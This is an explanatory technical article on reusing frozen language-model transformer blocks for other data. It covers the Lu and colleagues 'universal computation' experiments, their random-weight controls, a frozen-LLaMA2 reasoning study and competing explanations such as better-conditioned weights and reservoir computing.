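# Frozen Language-Model Blocks Reused on Images, Proteins and Numbers

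## What is frozen, what is trained, and what the tests ask

A frozen pretrained transformer is a neural network that was trained on text and is then used on another kind of data, with most of its weights held fixed. The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A developer adapting such a model to a new task usually keeps training all of its weights (full fine-tuning) or starts again from random weights (training from scratch). In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) instead froze most of the weights in GPT-2 and trained only some small parts around them to classify images, sort proteins by shape and manipulate strings of bits. OpenAI had originally trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of web text.

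The frozen model performed nearly as well as transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks. Lu and colleagues suggested that attention layers trained only on language learn computations that work on any sequence. Other researchers credit the numerical properties of the pretrained weights, the architecture combined with the parts that are still trained, or a translation of the new data into something that resembles language. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing exactly which weights changed and which scores on each task are above chance.

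### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of one, but in other uses it can be a patch of an image, an amino acid or a single bit. An input layer turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, the "base" size that all the counts below assume, this list has 768 entries. The model then adds to this a position embedding, a second list of 768 numbers that depends only on the token's place in the sequence, because the attention formula itself does not account for order.

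The resulting vectors pass through twelve blocks. Each block has a self-attention part and a feed-forward part.

Self-attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector it computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector with three weight matrices. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, is

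softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Division by √d keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors, which would make the next step nearly all-or-nothing. The result is the attention logit, the score of one token for another. The softmax exponentiates the logits in each row and divides by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding up to one. If a token has logits of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens, the weights come out at roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The token then receives the average of the three values under those weights, which is mostly the value of the first.

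Each layer of GPT-2 base has twelve attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own query, key and value weights and vectors of length 64. Another matrix combines their outputs. GPT-2 also has a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Only the last token can therefore collect information from the whole sequence. For classification tasks, Lu and colleagues read the answer from that token.

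The feed-forward part takes one token's vector at a time, expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and reduces the result to 768 numbers. It uses the same weights at every position and passes no information between positions.

Two smaller pieces matter a good deal later on. A residual connection adds the output of each part to its input instead of putting it in the input's place, so a token's original embedding can travel to the top of the network fairly intact even where the blocks do nothing useful with it. Layer norm comes before each part. It subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each number by a gain γ and adds a bias β:

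y = γ · (x − mean) / std + β

Each of the 768 entries has its own trainable gain γ and its own trainable β. A gain near zero removes an entry from the next computation, and a large gain makes it dominate.

### What freezing does

Training runs in a loop. The network computes an answer for an example, and a loss function measures how wrong the answer is. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and an optimizer uses it to adjust the weights. Freezing affects this last step, in which the optimizer leaves the frozen weights unchanged.

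Gradients still have to pass through those weights, though, because the input layer sits underneath them. If h₀ stands for the vectors entering the first block and h₁ to h₁₂ for the vectors leaving each block, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss L for the input weights W as

∂L/∂W = ∂L/∂h₁₂ · ∂h₁₂/∂h₁₁ · … · ∂h₁/∂h₀ · ∂h₀/∂W

All the factors in the middle depend on the frozen weights, which stay constant. Training therefore adapts the input layer to the blocks without changing the blocks to suit the task.

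*universal-computation* (2021), the code Lu and colleagues released, includes a short demonstration. It loads GPT-2, freezes everything except the layer norms and position embeddings, adds new input and output layers, and trains on a small bit task until accuracy passes 99%, after between 6,500 and 7,000 random examples. It then compares the trained model with a second copy of GPT-2, and every attention and feed-forward weight matches.

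Training only the output layer would take less compute. Gradients would not have to pass through the blocks, and one could run each example through the network once, store the result and fit a linear classifier to it. Lu and colleagues measured this as 500 to 2,000 times faster per pass through the data. But the input layer would stay random, so nothing would adapt the new data to the blocks.

The design drew interest because of how it handles token mixing, the movement of information from one position to another. The input layer, layer norm, feed-forward layers and output layer all process one token at a time, and each position embedding belongs to a single place in the sequence. Only attention moves information between positions, and its weight matrices come unchanged from a language model. The frozen model therefore combines two bits, or two patches of a photograph, using attention weights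 trained only on text.

That does not mean the attention patterns are fixed. Leaving out some bias terms, the logit between tokens i and j is

(W_Q yᵢ) · (W_K yⱼ) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the frozen query and key matrices and y is the output of the layer norm just before them. The gain and bias in that layer norm are trained, and the numbers going into it go back to a trained input layer. Training can thus steer which tokens attend to which without touching W_Q or W_K. In a blog post about the work, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained transformers as universal computation engines*, describe exactly this on one of their bit tasks, where learned input embeddings force the frozen attention onto the relevant bits.

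### Counting the trained weights

The trained interface is all the trained parts together. In the image task CIFAR-10, which has ten possible answers, Lu and colleagues feed each image to the model as 64 patches of 16 numbers. The count for GPT-2 base on this task is as follows.

| Trained part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 16 × 768, plus 768 biases | 13,056 |
| Position embeddings | 64 × 768 | 49,152 |
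| Layer norm gains and biases | 4 × 768 × 12 | 36,864 |
| Output layer | 768 × 10 | 7,680 |
| Total | | 106,752 |

The 4 in the third row comes from two layer norms per block, each with a gain and a bias. The paper swaps digits in two of these products, printing them as 36,684 and 49,512. The total is 0.086% of the network's 124 million weights. The share shrinks in bigger models, to 0.029% in GPT-2 XL, because the attention and feed-forward matrices grow with the square of the vector length, while the interface grows linearly.

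The released code trains slightly more parameters than this count. Each patch of a colour image has 48 numbers, 16 for each of three colours, and the code also trains a final layer norm after the last block. Together, these raise the total to about 133,000, or 0.11%.

The interface is a tenth of a percent of the size of the 124-million-parameter network, but this ratio slightly understates its capacity. A plain linear classifier on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image needs about 31,000 weights. The interface has more than three times as many, and they act at every layer of the network.

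Some later studies change this arrangement. Some vision researchers insert a single frozen block from a language model into a vision model and train the rest of the vision model. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) places a few middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer language model from Google, between a trained linear encoder and decoder.

### The seven tasks

Lu and colleagues chose seven tasks: two with bits, one with arithmetic expressions, three with images and one with proteins.

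In Bit Memory, the model receives five random strings of 1,000 bits, then a damaged copy of one of them in which each bit is blank with probability one half, and has to output the complete string. An earlier version of the task appeared in *Differentiable plasticity* (Miconi, Clune and Stanley, 2018), which used it to test whether recurrent networks could store patterns and retrieve one from a fragment. In Lu and colleagues' version, a bit is +1 or −1 and a blank is 0. Each string is split into twenty tokens of 50 bits, so the five strings and the damaged copy make 120 tokens. At each of the last twenty positions, the model has to output the complete 50 bits for that token.

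Accuracy on Bit Memory counts all 1,000 bits, including the visible ones. Half of the bits are visible and can be copied, and guessing gets half of the rest right, so a model that only copies and guesses scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Copying requires no attention, because the residual connections can carry the visible bits through the layers. A score of 75% therefore shows no retrieval of the hidden bits, and 87.5% is halfway between that baseline and perfect recall.

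In the Bit XOR task, the model reads two strings of five bits, one bit per token, and outputs their exclusive-or, which is 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they agree. It gives its answers at the last five positions, which hold the second string, so each answer also depends on the bit five positions earlier. One bit of a random pair carries no information about whether the two bits differ, so a model that doesn't mix information across tokens stays at 50% accuracy.

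In ListOps, the model must find the value of a nested expression. For [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], the inner minimum is 2, and the maximum of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 is 4. The answer is always one of ten digits, but in practice the floor for guessing is higher than 10%. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark from which Lu and colleagues took the task, describes models at 16 to 18% as only slightly above random chance, and its best model reached 37%. MAX and MIN probably make digits like 9 and 0 more common than others, in which case a model that always outputs the most common digit would score well above 10%. Expressions in *Long Range Arena* run to about 2,000 tokens, but the code of *universal-computation* keeps only the first 512, so longer expressions lose part of the information needed for the answer.

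MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits, each cut into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, but Lu and colleagues report 92% accuracy for a linear classifier on the raw pixels. A score has to exceed 92% before it provides much evidence about attention.

CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, each split into 64 patches, and random guessing gives 10% accuracy. CIFAR-10 LRA, the variant from *Long Range Arena*, uses the same photographs in grey, with one pixel per token. This makes the sequence 1,024 tokens long. Each token is a single brightness value that means almost nothing alone, and vertically adjacent pixels are 32 places apart in the sequence. A model has to assemble shapes from these pixels, so this task depends much more on token mixing than the version with patches.

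Remote homology detection comes from *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE* (Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019). The model receives a protein as a sequence of amino acids, of 25 kinds, and has to identify its fold, the overall shape of the molecule, from 1,195 possibilities. A uniform guess is right 0.08% of the time. Rao and colleagues kept entire evolutionary groups out of the training data, so a model cannot succeed just by recognising a close relative of a protein it was trained on. Scores on the task are low for all models. Lu and colleagues dropped proteins longer than 1,024 amino acids, about 2.6% of the data, and multiplied their accuracies by 0.9739, which in effect counts the dropped proteins as errors.

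Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-2's architecture with random weights in place of the pretrained ones, which gives a useful baseline besides pure guessing. When such a model is frozen and has the same trained interface, it is a frozen random control, the main comparison in this literature. In one variant, they trained only the output layer, which shows how well a linear readout of scrambled input can perform.

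| Task | One input | Answer | Guessing | Random blocks, only output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit Memory | 120 tokens of 50 bits | 1,000 bits | 75% | 75% |
| Bit XOR | 10 tokens of 1 bit | 5 bits | 50% | 50% |
| ListOps | 512 symbols | one of 10 digits | 10% (about 17% in practice) | 17% |
| MNIST | 64 patches | one of 10 digits | 10% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 patches | one of 10 classes | 10% | 20% |
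| CIFAR-10 LRA | 1,024 grey pixels | one of 10 classes | 10% | 11% |
| Remote homology | up to 1,024 amino acids | one of 1,195 folds | 0.08% | 2% |

Nearly every accuracy that Lu, Grover and colleagues report comes from a single training run with one random seed, according to the conference version of their paper, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2022). One run doesn't show how much a score would change if the training were repeated, so gaps of a point or two between models deserve little weight.

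### Content-independent computation

Lu and colleagues use "universal computation" to mean the ability to learn useful representations across different kinds of data. This is unrelated to Turing universality, and it is too loose to test on a single attention head. Content-independence is a narrower and more useful notion. An operation is content-independent if it does not depend on what the tokens stand for.

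Copying the previous token is easy to classify as content-independent, because only position matters. Finding the most similar earlier token is harder to classify. A head that does this uses content, because it compares tokens to decide where to attend, but it applies the same rule to words, bits and amino acids. Renaming the symbols consistently makes the distinction clearer. If the sequence A B C A becomes X Y Z X, a matching head at the last token still picks the first, so its operation counts as content-independent. A head that responds only to English verbs fails this test, because it stops responding once the verbs are replaced with other symbols.

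Bit XOR calls for an operation based on position, and Bit Memory for one based on similarity. Lu and colleagues plotted the attention weights in the first layer of the frozen model. On Bit XOR, each output token attended to the two positions it had to combine. On Bit Memory, the attention went to the string that matched the damaged copy, regardless of its position.

Attention is well suited to matching a damaged piece with its original. In a damaged piece of 50 bits, about 25 are still visible, so its dot product with the original is about 25. With an unrelated piece, the agreements and disagreements cancel to around zero, give or take 5. A head whose queries and keys preserved the bits could find the original in a single step, whatever the bits were. One head with vectors of length 64 has room for all 50 bits.

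An attention head of length 64 compares tokens along at most 64 of the 768 directions, and pretraining on text fixed which ones. The head can find matches in new data only if the input layer preserves the relevant differences along those directions. A real head may also be only partly content-independent. For example, it might match any repeated token but match names more strongly than commas. To establish that a head learned a general operation from text, an experimenter has to show that the same head does the same thing on several kinds of data, and that a random head with an equally well-trained input layer does not do it as well.

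## The case that language pretraining teaches general computation

Lu and colleagues argued mostly from the accuracy of whole networks. Their motivation was that text is plentiful, while labelled data for many other tasks is scarce. If attention layers trained on text work on any sequence, a developer could train them once and reuse them for images or proteins.

In ordinary transfer learning, a developer might train a network on a large image collection and then fine-tune it on a small one. This mainly transfers the high-level embeddings, which are the network's finished descriptions of images. In their blog post, Lu and colleagues propose transferring the "intermediate computation modules" instead, meaning the layers that build such descriptions. A procedure for comparing and combining tokens might help with a protein even though a description of a sentence does not.

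"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" uses a comparison from Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio to explain how one attention layer could serve several kinds of data. They likened attention to function calls in a programming language. The key gives an input's type (say, a decimal number), the value gives its content, and the function applies wherever the type fits. On this view, the trained input layer only has to give new data a type that the frozen layers already accept.

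It was far from obvious that this would work. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021, could imagine being convinced that it would fail, because attention patterns learned from language might throw away much of the information in new data, and a linear input layer might be too weak to prevent that.

The claim became somewhat bolder between versions. In June 2021, Lu and colleagues wrote that the layers "may have properties amenable to efficient universal computation". In the conference version, they wrote that the layers "may perform computation that is universal across modalities".

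### Scores against fully trained networks

The main comparison is between frozen GPT-2 and two models with all their weights trained on the task, a transformer and an LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal state at each step.

| Task | Frozen pretrained GPT-2 | Fully trained transformer | Fully trained LSTM |
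|---|---|---|---|
| Bit Memory | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 50.1% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 38% | 17.1% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 38.6% | 42% | 11.7% |
| Remote homology | 12.7% | 9% | 12% |

The frozen model still got every bit right on Bit XOR when Lu and colleagues lengthened the strings from 5 bits to 256. At that length, each answer depends on one specific bit 256 positions back, so the frozen attention layers can select a single token at long range.

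The comparison with the trained transformer is uneven because the models differ in size. The 72.1% on CIFAR-10 comes from GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 774 million weights, while the trained transformer has three layers. The 12-layer GPT-2 scores 68.2%, two points below the three-layer transformer. Lu and colleagues chose a small transformer because 12-layer ones trained from scratch tended to diverge or overfit on these fairly small datasets.

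Three of the transformer scores come from other papers. The ListOps and CIFAR-10 LRA scores are from Tay and colleagues. Lu and colleagues describe both models as having three layers, but the ListOps model had six, according to Tay and colleagues' appendix, and it scored 36.4%, not 38%. It also read the full expressions, unlike frozen GPT-2. The homology score is from Rao and colleagues, who used a 12-layer protein transformer with 38 million weights. When they first pretrained it on unlabelled proteins, it reached 21%, and their LSTM reached 26%. Pretraining on text therefore helps with proteins much less than pretraining on proteins does.

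Lu and colleagues regard the comparison as conservative because Tay and colleagues tuned their settings extensively, while the frozen models used one untuned learning rate on every task except homology. But the transformers Lu and colleagues trained themselves used the same untuned rate. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) found that fully trained models outperform frozen ones once the learning rate is tuned for both.

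The LSTM is a poor baseline. It scores 60.9% on Bit Memory, below the 75% achievable by copying and guessing. On Bit XOR it stays at chance even though the sequence is only ten tokens long and 768 units can easily store five bits. Both results look like training failures. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it did train properly, it has the best scores in the table.

### Pretrained blocks against random blocks

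We learn little about what language contributed from seeing a frozen language model match a trained network. A better test is to compare it with a control that has frozen random weights and whose remaining parameters are trained at the same learning rate. All models below have 12 layers.

| Task | Pretrained blocks | Random blocks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit Memory | 100% | 75.8% | 24.2 |
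| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 4.1 |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 38.6% | 36.1% | 2.5 |
| Remote homology | 12.7% | 9.3% | 3.4 |

The pretrained blocks do better than the random ones on six of the seven tasks and no worse on the seventh. Lu and colleagues point to MNIST, where the random network is about as accurate as a linear classifier on raw pixels (92%), and the pretrained network makes about a quarter as many errors. They conclude that the useful attention mechanisms may not be "fully specified by the architecture".

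Shah drew a more cautious conclusion from the same numbers. Apart from Bit Memory, the gaps between pretrained and random blocks are only about 2 to 6 points, which suggested to him that much of the performance comes from the transformer's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards certain kinds of solution. His point is clearer when scores are measured from chance. On CIFAR-10, random blocks score 51.7 points above chance, which is 89% of the 58.2 points that pretrained blocks score. On ListOps, measured from the practical floor of 17%, the share is 81%.

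The homology gap is also statistically weak. The fold-level test set has 718 proteins, so 3.4 points amount to about 24 of them. Sampling error on such a difference is about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. The direction is easier to trust than the size, because Rothermel and colleagues reran four of the tasks with three seeds each, and the pretrained blocks beat the random ones every time.

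Bit Memory is the exception to Shah's argument. Random blocks score barely above the copy-and-guess baseline on this task, while pretrained blocks recover every hidden bit. Retrieval by similarity is also a kind of content-independent operation that the theory predicts. But random blocks also reach 100% when each layer's weights have the same mean and standard deviation as in GPT-2, so this result alone can't show that the pretrained blocks learned retrieval from text.

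### Depth and token mixing

Accuracy at twelve layers is an insensitive test of attention, because even random attention has many chances to spread information in a deep stack. Lu and colleagues therefore kept only the first few blocks of GPT-2 and tested them on ListOps. They trained neither the input layer, which was random, nor the position embeddings.

They trained the layer norms and the output layer in one version, and only the output layer in a stricter one. Dashes mark combinations with no reported result.

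| Blocks kept | Pretrained, layer norms and output trained | Random, layer norms and output trained | Pretrained, output trained | Random, output trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 12% | – |
| 2 | 36% | 16% | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | 18% | – |
| 6 | 38% | 35% | 33% | – |
| 12 | – | – | 33% | 17% |
| 24 | – | – | – | 17% |

With two blocks, the pretrained network reaches 36%, close to the complete model's 38.4%, while the random network performs at chance. A two-block network has only about 14,000 trained weights (6,144 in the layer norms and 7,680 in the output layer). With six blocks, the random network nearly matches the pretrained one. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that pretrained layers mix tokens faster, and that the small gap at twelve layers obscures a large difference in what each layer does.

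The output-only version leaves almost no room for adaptation, because nothing learned on ListOps influences which tokens attend to which. Twelve pretrained blocks score 33%, while twelve random blocks score 17%, which is no better than guessing. Using 24 random blocks does not help.

These results are the paper's best evidence for the claim about attention. The random input layer gives each ListOps symbol an arbitrary vector, so GPT-2 never receives the word MAX or the digit 9 in a form it was trained on. What it learned about English or numbers therefore can't explain the gain, and whatever the blocks contribute has to work on unfamiliar symbols.

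These results call for caution, though, because Lu and colleagues report different scores for what appears to be the same configuration. With only its output layer trained, the pretrained model scores 33% on ListOps in the depth test but 15% in a separate table that varies which parts are trained. The scores on CIFAR-10 LRA also differ, at 24.7% and 17%. The procedures may differ, since the higher scores come from fitting a classifier to stored vectors without dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training), but Lu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. If 15% is the right number, the advantage over random blocks disappears in the output-only test.

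The depth tests also lack a control with random weights matched in magnitude to GPT-2's. Very small random query and key weights produce logits near zero, so the softmax spreads attention almost evenly over all tokens. Two layers with larger random weights might mix tokens better than two layers with weights of the default magnitude, without any training on text.

Rothermel and colleagues discovered that the code of Lu and colleagues, besides shortening the task's long expressions, dropped every closing bracket. A score of 36% therefore shows that useful information reached the last token, but not that the network worked out the nesting.

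### Convergence and model size

Pretrained blocks also need less training on most tasks. On Bit XOR, frozen GPT-2 converges in about 500 gradient steps and the random control in about 20,000. Both reach 100% accuracy, so the difference doesn't appear in the accuracy table. Lu and colleagues report that the pretrained model takes 10,000 steps on Bit Memory and the control 40,000, with 2,000 against 6,000 on ListOps and 300,000 against 600,000 on CIFAR-10 LRA. The speedup is fourfold on MNIST, but there is none on CIFAR-10 or homology.

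The two models converge to different accuracies on every task except Bit XOR, so the step counts don't measure how long each takes to reach the same accuracy. The counts probably understate the advantage of pretraining on tasks where the random control converges to a lower accuracy.

Larger language models also do better. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 68.2% with 12 layers to 69.8% with 24 and 72.1% with 36. Lu and colleagues connect this to underfitting. On CIFAR-10 LRA, the frozen model has nearly the same accuracy on its training images (38.5%) as on new ones (38.6%), whereas the three-layer transformer of Tay and colleagues gets 70% on training images and 42% on new ones. A model that can't fit its training data should benefit from more capacity. With most weights frozen, adding layers did not destabilise training.

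But size helps random blocks about as much. Their accuracy rises from 61.7% to 64.0% and then 65.7%, leaving them 6.5, 5.8 and 6.4 points behind the pretrained blocks. If bigger language models had learned better general computation, the gap should have widened. The interface also grows with the model, from 106,000 to 300,000 trained weights, which may account for some of the gain with both pretrained and random blocks.

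### Other architectures

To find out how much attention matters without pretraining, Lu and colleagues froze randomly initialized LSTMs and trained the parts around them. A standard three-layer LSTM got 34.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a 12-layer one got 10.8%, which is nearly chance. GPT-2 has residual connections and position embeddings, so they added both to the 12-layer LSTM, which then had about as many trained weights as the frozen transformer.

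| Frozen random network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer LSTM | 16.2% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| With residual connections | 16.8% | 70.9% | 34.4% | 10.4% |
| With position embeddings as well | 16.7% | 92.5% | 43.5% | 10.6% |
| Transformer | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 36.1% |

(The scores in the second row are identical to those of the plain three-layer LSTM in all four columns, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.)

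The improved LSTM is slightly ahead on MNIST but stays at chance on ListOps and CIFAR-10 LRA, the tasks with long sequences. A random LSTM carries each token through hundreds of random updates before the end of the sequence, whereas attention connects the last token directly to all the others. In their blog post, Lu and colleagues suggest that attention may already be a good starting point for many kinds of data because it acts as a filter that depends on the data.

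Going from the improved frozen LSTM to the frozen random transformer adds 18.2 points on CIFAR-10, and pretraining on text then adds 6.5. These results support attention in general more than attention trained on language. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that architecture accounts for most of the improvement.

Other language models give mixed results. Lu and colleagues tried BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words and has no causal mask; the T5 encoder, which was also trained to restore missing text; and Longformer, which mostly limits attention to nearby tokens to handle long documents.

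| Task | GPT-2 | BERT | T5 encoder | Longformer | GPT-2 with random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.4% | 38.3% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 68.8% | 64.7% | 66.8% | 61.7% |

On CIFAR-10, all four pretrained models beat the random control. On ListOps, T5 and Longformer perform at chance, about 17 to 19 points below a GPT-2 that was not trained on text. The paper's description of T5 as "slightly worse" understates this gap. Longformer's design can't fully explain its result, because a Longformer that Tay and colleagues trained from scratch reached 35.6% on ListOps. So pretraining on text doesn't reliably produce blocks that work on new symbols. Lu and colleagues left open whether the architecture, the training objective or the dataset makes the difference.

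BERT's good result on images has since held up at a larger scale. *Better Together* (2025) describes an image classifier whose blocks start from BERT's weights. Starting from these weights helped on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, both when the blocks stayed frozen and when all weights were trained. The paper credits the "semantic knowledge" of language models, or what BERT learned about the world, but the result fits equally well with BERT having learned a general way of processing sequences.

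### Frozen LLaMA2 on reasoning puzzles

*What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025) makes a related argument about a much larger model, LLaMA2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The paper responds to *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Bao and colleagues, 2024), which found that language models did badly on puzzles that require finding a pattern from a few examples.

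Yun and colleagues first repeated this test with an unmodified LLaMA2 and confirmed the poor scores. In one puzzle set, ACRE, the solver is shown objects along with a light that is on or off, and must decide whether another group of objects would turn the light on, would leave it off, or can't be judged from the evidence. LLaMA2 scored 26.4% on a text version, where guessing gives 33.3%. On RAVEN, where the task is to find the next figure in a series of shapes, it scored 12.9%, against 12.5% for guessing.

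They then trained only the token embedding layer and kept all blocks frozen. LLaMA2 now solved the text versions of ACRE and RAVEN almost perfectly. It performed about as well as a model adapted with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices throughout the network. It remained weak on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, where three quarters of the examples exceed 2,000 tokens.

The embedding layer is a small share of LLaMA2, but it has about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens with 4,096 weights each), more than all of GPT-2 base. Training mainly changes the entries for tokens that occur in the puzzles, though a few hundred of these entries still hold more than a million weights.

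A further experiment replaced the text descriptions with pictures. Yun and colleagues trained a two-layer vision transformer from scratch, together with a linear projection into LLaMA2's embedding space, and froze everything else, including the token embeddings. Besides ACRE they used MEWL, in which the model must learn invented words from six pictures and then choose which of five utterances fits a seventh. They gave the model whole pictures, cut-out images of single objects, or lists of each object's attributes and position.

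| Input to frozen LLaMA2 | Trained parts | ACRE, average | MEWL, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions in English | none | 27.5% | 40.6% |
| Whole pictures | vision encoder and projection | 75.1% | 41.1% |
| Object images | vision encoder and projection | 93.2% | 69.8% |
| Attribute lists | encoder with a linear layer | 90.9% | 65.5% |
| Attribute lists | encoder with a small nonlinear network | 94.1% | 77.7% |

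The encoder processes one object or one picture at a time, but ACRE requires comparing pictures, for example to notice that the light was on whenever a certain cube was present. As in the design of Lu and colleagues, only the frozen blocks can make that comparison.

The scores compare reasonably well with those of specialised systems. With object images, LLaMA2 gets 95.5% on the standard ACRE test, against 93.0% for IV-CL, a network pretrained on video. On ACRE's systematic split, it falls to 86.5%, behind three specialised networks at 92.6% to 99.2%. The scores within the MEWL average range widely, from 100% on colour words and 99.5% on number words to 17.3% on words for spatial relations, where guessing gives 20%.

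Yun and colleagues conclude that much of what a language model can do transfers to very different tasks, provided that someone adapts the input for each one. They argue that needing this adaptation doesn't count against abstraction, because a system that reasons over abstract representations has to receive them in a particular format. Most people consider rules written in the logic language Prolog abstract, for example, but nobody expects a Prolog system to run rules written in Python.

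They also tested what the trained embeddings had learned. After training on one RAVEN layout, the model needed only about 80 examples of a new layout to compete with a model trained directly on all 8,000. Most of this advantage remained when they shuffled the answers in the first round of training. The embeddings had apparently learned which tokens matter but little about the logic of the puzzles, which leaves more of the reasoning to the blocks. But the second round used correct answers, so the embeddings could still have learned part of the solution then.

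The study's main gap is the lack of a frozen random control. On CIFAR-10, GPT-2's random blocks achieved most of the accuracy of its pretrained blocks, so without a test of random LLaMA2 blocks we can't tell how much of the 93.2% depends on pretraining. The prompts also describe the ACRE puzzle in English, and the answers are English words, so the encoder could be translating pictures into something close to words. But LLaMA2 scores below chance when given accurate captions, so the trained vectors must supply something that the captions don't.

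Yun and colleagues concede that a tuned input layer might itself do some task-specific processing. They add that their results may reflect a good match between the inputs and the model's existing abilities rather than general abstract reasoning in a cognitive sense, and that distinguishing the two would require a better theory. Their experiments rely mainly on one language model and one prompt per task.

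### Limits that Lu and colleagues stated

Lu and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied particular models on a restricted set of tasks, and that the results for T5 and Longformer showed architecture can matter a great deal. They expected that repeating the experiments with later training methods might give different results. They found easily interpretable attention patterns on only two of the seven tasks, both of which used bits. They did not think that better initial weight statistics alone explained the benefit of language pretraining, but allowed that future work on initialization could change this.

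They also named pretraining on images, or on a mixture of domains, as a possible alternative to text. In the blog post, they called the benefit of pretraining on language an open question. Random blocks and blocks pretrained on bit strings could also work well, they wrote, but language "somehow" gave the best set of layers.

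## Three rival explanations

General computation learned from text could explain why Lu and colleagues' pretrained blocks beat random ones, but there are three other possible explanations. The pretrained weights might just make the layers around them easier to train. The architecture and the trained interface might account for most of the performance, with pretraining adding little. Or the input layer might turn images and bits into a form the language model can process as text.

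Hardly anyone argues that easier training is the full explanation, and the idea is known mainly from a control that Lu and colleagues ran to try to rule it out. Translation into text has the most experimental support, nearly all of it from work on images with captions.

### Better-conditioned weights

Gradients reach the input layer only through the frozen blocks, so training depends on how well those blocks pass signals forward and gradients back. On this view, pretraining on text makes the new task easier to optimise because it leaves the weights with a good scale and structure, and no particular operation, such as copying or matching, carries over.

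The scale of the weights alone can change attention a great deal. GPT-2's default initialization draws each weight from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. After layer norm, a token's 768 numbers have a standard deviation of 1, so each entry of a random query or key has a variance of 768 × 0.02², or about 0.31. The attention logit, which is the dot product of a query and a key divided by √64, then also has a standard deviation of about 0.31. Logits this similar spread attention almost evenly. On CIFAR-10 LRA, which has 1,024 tokens, a token needs a logit about 6.9 higher than all the others to receive half of the attention.

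Queries and keys both grow with the weights, so weights three times as large give logits nine times as large. Training can produce the same effect by raising the layer-norm gains, but that takes time, and each gain affects all twelve heads of a layer. This would fit the slow training of random blocks on Bit XOR.

The same concern applies to gradients. If each of twelve blocks halved the gradient along some direction, the input layer would receive only 1/4,096 of it. Residual connections reduce this shrinkage, but a problem is still hard to optimise when gradients are much larger in some directions than in others. Mathematicians call such a problem badly conditioned.

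Lu and colleagues tested a simple version of this view with random weights that had GPT-2's mean and standard deviation in each layer, which did better than default random weights on most tasks but worse on CIFAR-10. A defender could reply that two numbers per layer leave out most of a matrix's structure. (Research on time-series forecasting has looked at another property, gradient coherence, which is how well the gradients from different examples agree.)

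This reply makes the view more plausible but harder to tell apart from general computation. The logit between tokens i and j can also be written as

yᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) yⱼ / √d

If a head's query-key matrix acts like a positive multiple of the identity on the directions the head uses, the head scores tokens by their similarity, whatever the tokens represent. "Good structure for training" and "a learned matching operation" are both correct descriptions of this.

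### Architecture and trained interface

The second rival explanation is that attention with almost any reasonable weights mixes tokens in many ways, so the trained parts only have to select the mixtures useful for a task.

This is the idea behind reservoir computing. *Attention-Enhanced Reservoir Computing as a Multiple Dynamical System Approximator* (2025) defines it as the use of a fixed, randomly connected, high-dimensional system, the reservoir, with a trained readout layer. In a common form, the reservoir has a state r that changes with each input x:

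rₜ = tanh(A rₜ₋₁ + B xₜ)

The matrices A and B are random and stay fixed. The output is W_out rₜ, and training only fits W_out, usually by linear regression.

Exclusive-or shows why random features can be useful. No weighted sum of two bits a and b equals their exclusive-or, even with a constant added. But there are only four possible inputs, so with four random units of the form tanh(ua + vb + w), each with its own random u, v and w, some weighted sum of the units almost always gives the right answer for every input. This works even though none of the units computes exclusive-or, and the readout weights can be fitted without knowing what each unit computes.

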